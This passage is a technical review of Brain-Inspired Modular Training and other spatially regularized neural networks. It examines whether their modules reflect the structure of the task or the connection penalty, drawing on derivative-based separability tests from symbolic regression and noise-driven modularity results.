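# Do spatially regularized neural networks discover modules, or do their benchmark tasks supply them?

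## Neurons placed in space, a charge for long connections, and the question about modules

A spatially regularized neural network is an artificial neural network whose neurons have positions in space and whose training penalizes long connections. The idea comes from brains, where a long nerve fibre uses energy, takes up room and delays the signal. After training, most of the network's connections are often close to zero and the rest form visible clusters, from which a researcher can sometimes tell what the network computes. The best-known method is Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in *Seeing Is Believing* as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a trained network by how its parts work. The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in the journal *Entropy* on 30 December 2023, as part of the 2024 volume.

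The demonstrations use small tasks, including short formulas, modular addition, permutations and the handwritten digits in MNIST. Several of these tasks have separate parts by construction. When a network trained on such a task develops separate modules, the training method may have discovered them, or they may only reflect the division that the researchers supplied by choosing that task. A penalty on long connections may also produce clusters regardless of the task.

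### Why an ordinary network has no layout

Most of the BIMT experiments use fully connected networks, which arrange their neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps (gradient descent) to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Researchers often add a regularizer to the loss, a term that grows with the size of the weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives many of them towards zero, while the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares and keeps them all small.

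The neurons in this description have no positions. If two neurons in the same layer swap their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order, so the output for every input stays the same, and so does the loss. The L1 and L2 penalties also stay the same, because they sum over all weights regardless of order. A layer of 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and nothing in training favors one over another. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry is why artificial networks lack the modularity of brains.

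The conjecture covers two facts, but the symmetry explains only why neurons that work together do not end up side by side. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), which applies BIMT to recurrent networks (networks whose neurons feed back into one another), makes this narrower claim. But relabelling neurons does not change which neurons connect to which. A network made of two unconnected halves would still have two unconnected halves if its neurons were shuffled together on the page.

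We need another explanation for why ordinary training seldom produces such halves, and Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) offer one in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained networks on four independent functions, each with its own input and output. A network can solve this task by keeping four channels separate, but it can also mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later, and there are vastly more ways to do the second. An L2 penalty does not help, because rotating the channels into one another leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Without a suitable regularizer or noise, their networks came out mixed even though the task was highly modular.

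### The three steps of BIMT

BIMT first gives every neuron coordinates. The neurons of a layer stand at equal intervals on a line of length A, and successive layers lie a vertical distance y* apart. A connection from a neuron at horizontal position x to a neuron in the next layer at position x' then has the length

d = |x − x'| + y*

This formula is from the journal version. The preprint has an extra factor of A in front of |x − x'|, which would count the width of the layer twice because the positions already range from 0 to A.

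The second step changes the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × connection cost

The connection cost is the sum, over all weights, of the weight's absolute value times the length d of its connection. Biases enter in the same way, with y* as their length. λ sets how much the cost matters relative to accurate prediction. Because d is a sum, the connection cost splits into an ordinary L1 penalty, multiplied by y*, and a second part that depends on horizontal distance alone. With A = 0, only the L1 part remains. BIMT therefore pushes the network towards both fewer and shorter connections, and comparing it with an unpenalized network cannot separate the two effects. Comparing it with a network trained with plain L1 comes closer to separating them.

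For the formula tasks, Liu and colleagues set A = 2 and y* = 0.1. A connection that runs straight to the next layer has length 0.1. One that runs from one edge to the opposite edge has length 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, so its penalty per unit of weight is about 21 times as large. They set λ to 0.001 for the first 5,000 training steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 for the last 5,000. In the middle phase, a single edge-to-edge weight of size 1 adds 0.021 to the loss, nearly three times the prediction loss of 0.0074 that the finished networks reached on the first formula. The relative penalty on long connections is smaller for modular addition and MNIST, where y* = 0.5 and the ratio is 5.

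The third step deals with a weakness of gradient descent. Suppose a neuron at the right edge of its layer works mainly with inputs at the left edge. To move that work leftwards gradually, training would have to shrink the neuron's weights while building up matching weights elsewhere, and the predictions could get worse along the way. BIMT instead swaps neurons directly. Every 200 training steps, it scores each neuron by the total size of its incoming and outgoing weights and picks the highest-scoring few in each layer (six for the formulas). It swaps each of these with the neuron in the same layer that gives the largest reduction in connection cost, if any swap reduces it. Because of the symmetry described above, the swaps do not change the function the network computes.

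The method also swaps input and output neurons, except for the pixels of MNIST images. So when a published diagram shows two related inputs next to each other, the method has usually put them there. The user still chooses the space, and Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that this may require some prior knowledge of the task.

Liu and colleagues describe the distance weighting and the swaps as new, but the weighting has at least one close precedent. *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks* (2019) already used an L1 penalty scaled by distance, called transport cost, together with a term that kept neurons from crowding. Jacobs and Jordan studied the general idea earlier, in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992).

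### Modules in the wiring and modules in the work

A module is a group of neurons that connect strongly among themselves and weakly to the rest of the network. Structural modularity is the degree to which the graph of weights falls into such groups. Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts of the network do different jobs. Measuring functional modularity requires looking at what the parts do, for example by probing or ablation. Probing means freezing the trained network and training a small separate classifier to read a piece of information from one part's activity. Ablation means switching a part off to see what the network can no longer do.

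A network can be structurally modular without its modules doing distinct jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module its own MNIST digit. The network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity. In principle, each module needs only to recognise its own digit and receive one bit from the other module. Béna and Goodman then varied the share of possible connections between the modules. Newman's Q, the usual score for structural modularity, cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal modules, and it reaches 0.4 when about one in nine of the possible connections between them exists. Even with Q above 0.4, the modules specialized only weakly, and each still carried a good deal of information about the other's digit. Specialization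 rose steeply only when almost no connections were left. A clean wiring diagram therefore cannot establish that BIMT's modules have distinct jobs. The result does not show that they lack them, because Béna and Goodman fixed the modules in their own networks by hand.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues call a network anatomically modular when neurons with similar functions also lie close together and connect strongly. To test for this, they compared the trained networks with versions in which the positions of the important neurons had been shuffled 10,000 times. Networks trained with BIMT clustered in space far more than their shuffled versions, while networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty did not. This rules out chance placement, but the clustering was almost inevitable, because BIMT penalizes distance and moves neurons to reduce the penalty. The networks were trained on 20 cognitive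 tasks built from shared subtasks, and recurrent networks trained on such tasks develop functional clusters without any spatial penalty. BIMT's clearest contribution in that experiment was therefore to place the neurons of each cluster close together.

### Two senses of "imposed"

The claim that BIMT's modules are imposed can mean that the task's design imposed them. In one of the benchmark formulas, one output depends only on the second and fourth inputs and another only on the first and third, so whoever wrote the formula knew beforehand that a network could solve it in two unconnected halves.

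The penalty on long connections can also impose modules, even if the task has no parts, because neurons that connect only to near neighbours form a graph that is easy to cut into regions with few connections between them. The modularity score can therefore reflect the strength of the penalty as well as the task. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), the modularity of spatial networks with a distance cost kept rising as the regularization grew stronger, whereas in the other networks it peaked earlier. Béna and Goodman add that BIMT, like another method that minimizes connection costs, needed an extra regularization or optimization technique before modular structure appeared, so that technique may also contribute to the result.

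"Discovered" should mean that the network reveals a division that exists in the task but that the training objective did not specify. BIMT's objective does not specify any modules, how many there should be, or which inputs belong together. When training separates the two halves of the formula above, it has therefore discovered the division, even though whoever designed the task put it there. The same modules can be both imposed, in the first sense, and discovered.

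Qian and colleagues' work illustrates the difference between discovering how a task divides into parts and being told. Their regularizer penalizes large outgoing weights on strongly active neurons and is not spatial. With it, the number of training examples a network needed to reach the modular solution grew exponentially with the number of independent parts. They estimate that a learner told in advance which input belongs to which output would need only about as many examples as a single part requires.

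Recovering a known division is a positive control. It shows that the method can produce modules when a task has parts, but not whether an unfamiliar task has parts. If the method also produces modules on tasks without parts, then finding modules on an unfamiliar task is not evidence that the task has them. Liu and colleagues state their aim as "to let modularity emerge from non-modular networks when possible". "When possible" implies that modularity should not emerge on some tasks. Yet they also report that "in all cases, BIMT can result in modular and sparse networks", which fits that aim only if all their tasks have parts.

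### Four combinations of task and penalty

Crossing the task with the penalty gives four combinations, and each answers a different question.

| | No connection cost | Connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task splits | Does ordinary training find the split unaided? | Can the method recover a split known to exist? |
| Task does not split | How modular does a network look by chance? | Does the cost create modules that match nothing in the task? |

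The decisive test is to train a network with the penalty on a task that does not split into subtasks. If modules appear as clearly there as on other tasks, they are not evidence of structure in any task. If no modules appear, then modules on other tasks are evidence of structure in those tasks. If weaker modules appear, the penalty produces some modularity by itself, and only the additional modularity on other tasks can count as a sign of structure in them.

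Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, got the intermediate result, using networks that evolved by mutation and selection instead of learning by gradient descent. In their splitting task, networks received patterns on an eight-pixel retina and had to detect whether both the left and the right half contained an object. Median Q was 0.18 under selection for performance alone and 0.42 under selection for performance and low connection cost. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56 per cent of runs with the cost and in none without it. In a task that does not split, networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. The connection cost raised modularity there too, though not as far as on the splitting task.

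In those experiments the penalty alone produced some modularity, and a task with parts increased it. The figures cannot be applied to BIMT, because the evolved networks had at most eight neurons in a hidden layer and only four possible values for a weight. The same design could be used to test BIMT, but the BIMT experiments cover only part of it. The journal version reports eight tasks, each trained with no penalty, with plain L1, and with BIMT, but Liu and colleagues do not present any of them as a control without parts. They also write that further work needs a "rigorous definition of task modularity". Without one, nobody can say with confidence which of the eight tasks belong in the bottom row of the table.

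## Symbolic-regression targets: the structure already in the formula

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that reproduces a table of numbers, and BIMT's first experiments follow the same form. Liu and colleagues pick a formula, draw every input at random from between −1 and 1, compute the outputs, and train a network to predict them without giving it the formula. Because the researchers know the formula, they can use a little calculus to determine whether the task splits into parts before any training starts. This is easier to determine for the formulas than for BIMT's other tasks.

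### Three ways a function can split

The partial derivative ∂y/∂x measures how fast an output y changes with an input x when every other input stays fixed. Three patterns in these derivatives correspond to three kinds of separable target.

A target has disjoint outputs when different outputs depend on different inputs. The test for this uses the Jacobian matrix, a grid of first derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each input. If the rows and columns can be reordered so that every entry outside a set of blocks along the diagonal is zero for all input values, then no input affects outputs in two different blocks, and a network can solve the task in unconnected pieces. The test is uninformative for a task with only one output.

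A target is additive when it has the form f = g(u) + h(v), where u and v are disjoint groups of inputs. The derivative of f with respect to an input in u doesn't depend on v, so the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂uᵢ∂vⱼ is zero for every uᵢ and vⱼ. Conversely, if all these mixed derivatives are zero throughout a box of input values, f is additive there. Taking the logarithm of the absolute value turns a product g(u) × h(v) into a sum, so the same test can find products.

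Compositional targets have the form f = F(h(u), v), in which the inputs in u affect the output only through one intermediate number, h. By the chain rule, the derivative of f with respect to any input in u is the derivative of h multiplied by ∂F/∂h. That factor may depend on v, but it is the same for every input in u, so it cancels in a ratio:

(∂f/∂u₁) / (∂f/∂u₂) = (∂h/∂u₁) / (∂h/∂u₂)

The right-hand side contains no input from v, so a group of inputs passes the test if the ratios of derivatives within the group do not change when the other inputs change. *On functions computed on trees* (2019) gives the condition without fractions. If f combines x and y first and z later, then f_xz × f_y = f_yz × f_x, where the subscripts stand for derivatives. *PDE constraints on smooth hierarchical functions computed by neural networks* (2020) proves that conditions of this type are also sufficient, at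 least near a point, if certain first derivatives are nonzero.

An additive target always passes the composition test, because g(u) can serve as the intermediate number. A target can pass the composition test without being additive, so a compositional split is the weaker property. The test is trivial for a group of one input, because there is no ratio to check, and for a group containing all the inputs, because no other inputs are left to vary.

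### The tests applied to the four formulas

Liu and colleagues named three of their formulas after the property they wanted to show. The independence formula has two outputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄), y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The output y₁ depends only on x₂ and x₄, and y₂ depends only on x₁ and x₃, so the Jacobian has two blocks when the inputs are ordered x₂, x₄, x₁, x₃. The mixed derivative of y₁ in x₂ and x₄ is zero, so y₁ is the sum of a function of x₂ and a function of x₄. The output y₂ is not additive, because its mixed derivative is 6(x₁ + x₃), but its two first derivatives are equal, so it depends on x₁ and x₃ only through their sum.

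The feature-sharing formula has three outputs, x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². The last output depends on every input, so the Jacobian forms a single block. But all the mixed second derivatives are zero, which means each output is a sum of functions of one input. Subtracting each output from the next leaves x₂² and x₃², so the target is three functions of separate inputs followed by fixed additions. A network's last layer takes weighted sums, so it can do these additions after earlier layers compute the three squares in separate channels.

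In the composition formula, the single output is the distance between two points in a plane:

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

The formula's mixed derivative in x₁ and x₃ is −(x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄)/y³, which is generally not zero, so the formula is not additive. The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are (x₁ − x₂)/y and −(x₁ − x₂)/y. Their ratio is −1 whatever x₃ and x₄ are, and the ratio of the derivatives with respect to x₃ and x₄ is also −1 whatever x₁ and x₂ are. The formula is therefore compositional, with the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. If the network had to predict y² instead of y, the task would be additive.

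The product formula, which Liu and colleagues used to compare training methods, has the outputs

y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃, y₂ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃

Each output depends on all four inputs, so no reordering makes the Jacobian block-diagonal. But the only nonzero mixed derivatives are those for x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃, and two hidden products are enough to compute both outputs. Here too, replacing the outputs with their sum and difference would make the target disjoint, since y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁x₄ and y₁ − y₂ = 2x₂x₃.

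| Formula | Disjoint outputs | Additive parts | Compositional parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Yes: {x₂, x₄} and {x₁, x₃} | y₁ splits into x₂ and x₄; y₂ does not split | y₂ depends only on x₁ + x₃ |
| Feature sharing | No | Each input separately | Same as the additive parts |
| Composition | Only one output | None | {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄} |
| Products | No | {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₃} | Same as the additive parts |

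Liu and colleagues chose formulas that each have "certain modular properties". Only the independence formula has disjoint outputs, but every formula passes at least one test, so none can serve as the missing control, a formula without parts. One suitable control is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁. Its mixed second derivatives all equal 1, and the ratio of its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ is (x₂ + x₃)/(x₁ + x₃), which changes with x₃. The other pairs fail in the same way by symmetry, and taking logarithms does not help.

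### What the trained networks contained

On the independence formula, BIMT produced a network in two parallel parts, one for x₁ and x₃ and the other for x₂ and x₄. So few connections remained that Liu and colleagues could write out what each part computes. Their networks use the SiLU activation function, σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z/2 is subtracted from σ(z), what remains is symmetric about zero and close to z²/4 for small z, so a single neuron plus a linear term can imitate a square. In the trained network this came out as

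x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

which gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1. The network's sine is cruder. It uses two SiLU neurons, one feeding the other, and gives 0.30 at x₄ = 1, where sin(πx₄) is zero. The wiring is therefore easier to read than the functions: it shows correctly which inputs belong together, while the curves inside each part are rough copies of the terms in the formula.

The network for the feature-sharing formula had a hidden layer with only three active neurons, which corresponded to x₁², x₂² and x₃². Three neurons are the fewest that could carry three independent outputs without loss, but they could in principle have carried the outputs themselves, or any other reversible mixture of the squares. The match between single neurons and single squares is therefore a real finding about the kind of solution BIMT tends to produce.

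For the composition formula, Liu and colleagues call the quantity under the square root *I* and report that the only active neuron in one hidden layer was "highly correlated with *I*". A high correlation was likely however the network computed the formula, because all its information about the output y has to pass through that neuron, and any neuron from which later layers can compute y also determines *I*, which is y². Their plot of the network's output against the neuron's activity is stronger evidence. The curve followed a square root, so the neuron held something close to *I* itself, up to a shift and a scale, and the later layers took the root, which is the order in which a person would write the formula.

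BIMT's network for the product formula also contained two parallel modules. Liu and colleagues compared five training variants on this formula, and BIMT produced the simplest circuit.

These descriptions rest on one published diagram per formula. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that the graphs "can be quite sensitive to random seeds", although they share a common global structure. They illustrate this with modular addition, not the formulas, so it is unclear how often the two-part or three-feature layout appears across repeated runs.

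### What the clean layouts cost in accuracy

The 2023 preprint gives one mean squared error for each formula with BIMT and one without. The journal version averages these errors over five random seeds and also includes results for plain L1.

| Formula | Preprint, without BIMT | Preprint, BIMT | Journal, no penalty | Journal, L1 | Journal, BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | (5.2 ± 1.0) × 10⁻³ | (7.9 ± 0.8) × 10⁻³ | (7.4 ± 1.0) × 10⁻³ |
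| Feature sharing | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | (1.1 ± 0.4) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.2 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵ | (8.0 ± 1.5) × 10⁻⁵ |
| Composition | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | (1.2 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴ | (1.8 ± 0.4) × 10⁻⁴ | (1.3 ± 0.3) × 10⁻³ |

The averages confirm the preprint. BIMT raises the loss by about 40 per cent on the independence formula, about sevenfold on feature sharing and about elevenfold on composition. Liu and colleagues call this a "modest" drop in performance, which is fair if judged by how much of the target the networks still explain. If the loss is averaged over the outputs, the error left by BIMT is about 0.5 per cent of the outputs' variance for independence and composition and about 0.05 per cent for feature sharing, so the networks have clearly learned their tasks.

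The factors matter more for the comparison with plain L1. On feature sharing and composition, L1 raises the loss little or not at all, while BIMT's loss is about seven times L1's on each. On the independence formula, their losses differ by no more than the spread across seeds. This may be because a network in two unconnected halves needs no long connections and so incurs little distance penalty, whereas outputs that share features need connections across the layer. Or the independence formula may be hard to fit, since even the unpenalized networks had their largest loss there, which left the penalty less accuracy to reduce. Three formulas are too few to decide between these explanations.

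### Finding the same splits in an ordinary network

Years before BIMT, one of its inventors helped develop software that finds such splits without a spatial penalty. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) trained an ordinary fully connected network on a table of data and used it as a stand-in for the unknown function. The data rarely contain the exact input combinations that a test needs, but a fitted network can predict the output for any of them.

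Their test for additive splits needs no derivatives. It takes four points at the corners of a rectangle, changing one group of inputs along one side and the other group along the other. If the function is additive, three corners determine the fourth:

f(u, v) = f(u, c) + f(b, v) − f(b, c)

Here b and c are reference values, for which Udrescu and Tegmark use the averages of the inputs. The composition formula clearly fails this test for additivity. If every reference value is zero, the distance is 0 when all inputs are zero and 1 when only x₁ or only x₃ is changed to 1. An additive function would therefore give 2 when both are 1, but the true value is √2, about 1.41. The software accepts a split if the typical mismatch is below ten times the network's prediction error. To test for products, it multiplies and divides where the formula above adds and subtracts.

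This test cannot find compositional splits. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) added tests for those, based on the gradient (the list of first derivatives) of a fitted network with four hidden layers and tanh activations. To test whether two inputs form a group, the software holds them fixed, fills in the remaining inputs from other rows of the data, and computes the gradient with respect to the pair each time. It compares only the gradients' directions. If the direction stays the same, the pair affects the output through one intermediate number. For BIMT's composition formula, the gradient with respect to x₁ and x₂ always lies along the line (1, −1), so the pair passes. The software measures how much the direction varies for groups of up to three inputs and proposes the group with the least variation.

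The composition formula was one of the software's test problems. It appears in the Feynman database, a collection of equations from Feynman's physics lectures, as the distance between two points. Udrescu and colleagues recovered the exact formula even after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the output, the highest level they tried. The earlier version had tolerated noise of only 0.0001. They also recovered x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, a longer formula similar to the product formula, at the same noise level of 0.1.

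The other BIMT formulas look no harder for AI Feynman. Six of the eight outputs in the four formulas are polynomials of degree three or less, and AI Feynman fits polynomials up to degree four before testing for splits. The remaining two outputs are the distance and x₂² + sin(πx₄). The additive test would split x₂² + sin(πx₄) into two functions of one input, both short enough for AI Feynman's search through candidate formulas.

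### Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives

A network that fits the data well may not show how the task divides, because training rewards correct outputs and does not check derivatives. *KAN 2.0* (2024), which shares its first author with BIMT, illustrates this with a small ripple, ε sin(x/ε), added to a function. With ε = 0.01, the ripple changes the function by at most 0.01 but changes its second derivative by up to 100. Trained networks are unlikely to contain anything so extreme, but a test that looks for second derivatives of exactly zero is sensitive to much smaller ripples.

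*KAN 2.0* nevertheless reports that an ordinary fully connected network can reveal the structure of simple formulas. It tests the network's function repeatedly for additive, product and compositional splits until the function is broken into a tree of parts. On (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², which resembles BIMT's composition formula, the network yielded the correct tree once it had trained long enough. It also yielded the correct tree on sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), but earlier in training the tests wrongly indicated that all three inputs were separate factors. The results could also depend on the random seed and on the threshold for counting a derivative as zero.

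Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) report in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* that, for harder equations, standard networks are generally too inaccurate for these tests and lead to missed and false splits. They write that the additive test becomes unreliable when errors in the second derivatives reach about 10 per cent. Their own type of network has formulas for its derivatives and reduces the error in mixed derivatives by a median factor of about 1,200 compared with ordinary networks trained in the usual way. With it they recovered all 120 equations of the Feynman benchmark from noise-free data. They attribute the improvement in finding splits to better derivatives, but the later search for formulas also contributed to the number of equations recovered.

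*Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026) keeps an ordinary network, with hidden layers of the same sizes as in AI Feynman 2.0, and changes the score. The error in the mixed second derivative for a separable pair of inputs can be as large as the real derivative for a coupled pair, so its size alone can't distinguish them. The method therefore multiplies this derivative by the function's value and divides by the product of the two first derivatives. The result is zero for an additive pair and around 1 otherwise. For x₁ and x₃ in BIMT's composition formula, it is exactly 1 wherever it is defined. The method then tries several thresholds and discards any grouping from which the network cannot reconstruct its own outputs.

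Other recent systems also look for splits in a fitted function. *KAN-SR* (2025) applies the original AI Feynman tests to a small network. *A Neural Symbolic Model for Space Physics* (2025) ranks pairs of inputs by a separability score and sets its threshold adaptively, and *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses ratios of derivatives. Finding splits from a fitted network is now a routine step in symbolic regression, but it requires a careful fit and a sensible threshold.

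BIMT's networks would be poorly suited to these tests. On the composition formula, BIMT's typical error is about 3 per cent of the target's typical size, compared with about 1 per cent without the penalty. Udrescu and Tegmark's fitted networks had errors between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent on their equations. The comparison is loose, because they used larger networks and different ranges of data, but it shows that BIMT loses accuracy that is especially important for derivative tests.

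### What a visible graph adds

Liu and colleagues argue that symbolic regression usually "either succeeds gloriously or fails miserably". They present BIMT as a supplement that reveals a formula's high-level structure when symbolic regression fails to find the formula. In a blog post, *Symbolic Regreesion?*, Liu calls this approach "structure regression". He points out that most curves one could draw on paper have no neat formula, but a function built from them may still be a sum of independent parts. Structure regression succeeds if it finds that the function is a sum, even if no one can write a formula for each term. When a formula does exist, knowing the structure makes it easier to find.

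Finding structure without symbols is a reasonable goal, but the derivative tests serve it too. They run on the fitted network before the search for symbols, and they can succeed even when that search fails. Udrescu and colleagues describe two such cases. In one, the target was a complicated function of α multiplied by (β − 5). The software separated α and β into factors but could not identify the function of α. In the other, it separated two of four inputs from the rest but could not identify tanh, which was missing from its list of basic functions. The all-or-nothing objection therefore applies to the last stage of AI Feynman, but not to the derivative tests, which are the stage that competes with BIMT.

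The BIMT experiments do not test the objection either. All the targets are short formulas without noise, and Liu and colleagues do not report running AI Feynman on the same data. A persuasive case would be a function with no simple formula, for which the derivative tests give a wrong or unstable grouping and BIMT repeatedly finds the right one. Liu's post lists fields where he expects structure regression to be useful, from fluid mechanics to economics, but its examples are the same three formulas.

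Still, the graph offers some things that the tests do not. AI Feynman treats each output as a separate problem, so on the feature-sharing formula it would return three answers, and the user would have to notice that x₁² occurs in all of them. BIMT's graph shows one neuron feeding all three outputs. The graph also shows where in the network an intermediate quantity is computed, which a test on inputs and outputs cannot do. That matters to someone who wants to understand the network and not just the function, although BIMT has reshaped this network, so its wiring does not show how an ordinarily trained network solves the task. Finally, the user does not have to decide beforehand which kinds of split to look for.

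Reading a graph by eye still requires a threshold. Liu and colleagues draw every connection with a thickness proportional to its weight, and explain that the graphs look sparse because the eye cannot see very thin lines. Two parts that look separate may still exchange a little information, and the amount depends on the strength of the penalty.

The two approaches also tend to err in different directions. Udrescu and colleagues expect a network that has fitted noise to look less modular than the true function, so their method should be more likely to miss a formula than to invent one. The false splits in NestyNet's comparison and in the early training runs of *KAN 2.0* show that this does not always hold. Still, ordinary training does not reward a split, whereas BIMT trades higher prediction loss for lower connection cost. If representing a weak dependence between two groups of inputs adds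 more to the connection cost than it takes off the prediction loss, BIMT will remove it, and the graph will show a cleaner division than the task has. The four formulas could not reveal this error because the division is exact in all of them.

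## What the penalty adds when the task splits

A task can divide exactly into parts without the trained network doing so. Qian and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on four independent functions, a very simple case of disjoint outputs. Ordinary training left the functions mixed within the network. The functions were random and nonlinear, and the four inputs varied independently and uniformly between −2 and 2.

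Qian and colleagues then repeated the training with random noise added to the activity of the hidden neurons. The noise had a mean of zero and a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity. With α = 0 (additive noise), the noise is equally strong in every neuron. With α = 1 (Poisson noise), its variance is proportional to activity, roughly as in biological neurons. With α = 2 (multiplicative noise), its standard deviation is proportional to activity. Additive noise left the wiring mixed, while Poisson and multiplicative noise both produced four separate clusters, one for each function. The task was the same every time, so the task alone cannot explain the clusters.

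### Counting clusters by a gap in the eigenvalues

To count clusters, Qian and colleagues ask which neurons in a layer draw on the same sources. They take the weights entering each neuron, ignore their signs and rescale them so that their squares add up to 1. For each pair of neurons, they multiply the matching weights and add up the products. The resulting similarity is 1 if the two neurons use the same sources in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The similarities form a matrix S. If D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the random-walk Laplacian is

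L = I − D⁻¹S

The entries of D⁻¹S are the probabilities of a random walk that steps between neurons in proportion to their similarity. If a group of neurons shares no sources with the rest, the walk cannot leave it, and each such closed group adds one eigenvalue of exactly 0 to L.

For example, the Laplacian of two neurons with similarity c has eigenvalues 0 and 2c/(1 + c). If the neurons share no sources, both eigenvalues are 0, which means two clusters. If their sources are identical, the eigenvalues are 0 and 1, which means one cluster. A similarity of 0.1 gives 0 and 0.18, which means two clusters with a little leakage between them.

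For a whole layer, the method sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and finds the biggest jump. A layer that keeps the four functions separate has four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1, so the jump comes between the fourth and the fifth. The modularity score is the size of that jump, the fourth eigengap.

The score depends only on weights, so it measures structural modularity. In this task, however, complete structural separation is nearly enough to show functional modularity too. If each of the four clusters in a layer connects only to its counterpart in the next, the second input cannot affect the first output.

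### Mixing early and unmixing late

Training can fail to split a network even when its task splits. For example, a network can copy two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs through two linear hidden neurons. In a split network, each hidden neuron carries one input, and four of the eight weights are 1 while the others are 0. In a mixed network, the hidden neurons could carry 0.71(x₁ + x₂) and 0.71(x₁ − x₂). The output layer then recovers x₁ from their sum and x₂ from their difference, again with weights of size 0.71. Both networks give the same outputs for every input, so their prediction loss is the same.

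Only some of the penalties do. In the table, the two neurons in each layer are a distance of 1 apart and y* = 0.1, as in BIMT's formula experiments.

| Wiring | Sum of squared weights (L2) | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Connection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 4 | 5.66 | 3.39 |

Dividing a weight of 1 between two connections of 0.71 leaves the L2 penalty unchanged, because each has a square of 0.5. Every other rotation also leaves it unchanged, so L2 gives the split network no advantage. Under L1, the two weights add up to 1.41, so the mixed network's penalty is 41 per cent higher than the split network's. With four channels, an even mixture has twice the L1 penalty of the split network. Its connection cost is 8.5 times as high, because the additional connections are also the long ones.

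In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for linear autoencoders, which encode their inputs in a hidden layer and then reconstruct them. If the encoding strength of each variable is fixed, the squared weights are smallest whenever the codes for different variables are at right angles. A split code has this property, but so does every rotation of it. Qian and colleagues only conjecture that an L2 penalty will not separate the channels in general nonlinear networks, though their three-layer network trained with L2 did stay mixed.

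The same argument explains the failure of additive noise. In a network with one hidden layer, noise of strength σ in the hidden neurons adds on average

σ² × Σ w² |h|^α

to the squared error, where the sum runs over the connections from the hidden layer to the outputs. When α = 0, the activity drops out and leaves σ² times the sum of squared weights, which is an L2 penalty.

Speed may also favor mixing. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied ReLU networks, whose neurons pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero. The networks had to report the properties of an item, some of which depended on which of three contexts applied. They showed that such a network learns like a set of linear pathways that switch on and off with the context. Each context-specific pathway was active in two contexts but produced outputs for all three, which created errors that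 other pathways learned to remove. Sharing pathways reduced the loss faster than a strictly modular arrangement would have, and the tendency to share grew with more contexts and more hidden layers. The contexts share the same items as inputs, so the result applies to four independent functions only by analogy. Still, it suggests that gradient descent can favor mixing for a reason other than the number of mixed solutions.

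### Why a linear network stayed mixed

As a control, Qian and colleagues trained a linear network without biases to copy four inputs to four outputs, under the multiplicative noise that had separated the nonlinear network. The linear network stayed densely mixed. They conclude that the nonlinearity and the biases are probably essential, but the control cannot show which matters more, because it removed both and replaced the four functions with simpler ones.

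Their formula for the added error may explain why the noise had no effect. In a linear network with one hidden layer and independent inputs centred on zero, the average error from multiplicative noise depends on each hidden neuron's sum of squared incoming weights times its sum of squared outgoing weights. Rotating the channels changes neither sum, so the noise adds no more error to the mixed network than to the split one, even though the noise depends on activity.

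However, a linear network can split when only one input at a time is nonzero. Under this condition, Poisson noise divided the 32 hidden neurons of a one-layer network into four groups. The error formula then contains the absolute values of the incoming weights instead of their squares, so mixing does increase the error.

### The argument from cancellation

In a mixed network, every unwanted influence has to cancel. In the two-input example, x₂ reaches the first output along two paths, with strengths of +0.5 and −0.5. Qian and colleagues write the general case as

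y₁ = f₁(x₁) + g₁(x₂, x₃, x₄)

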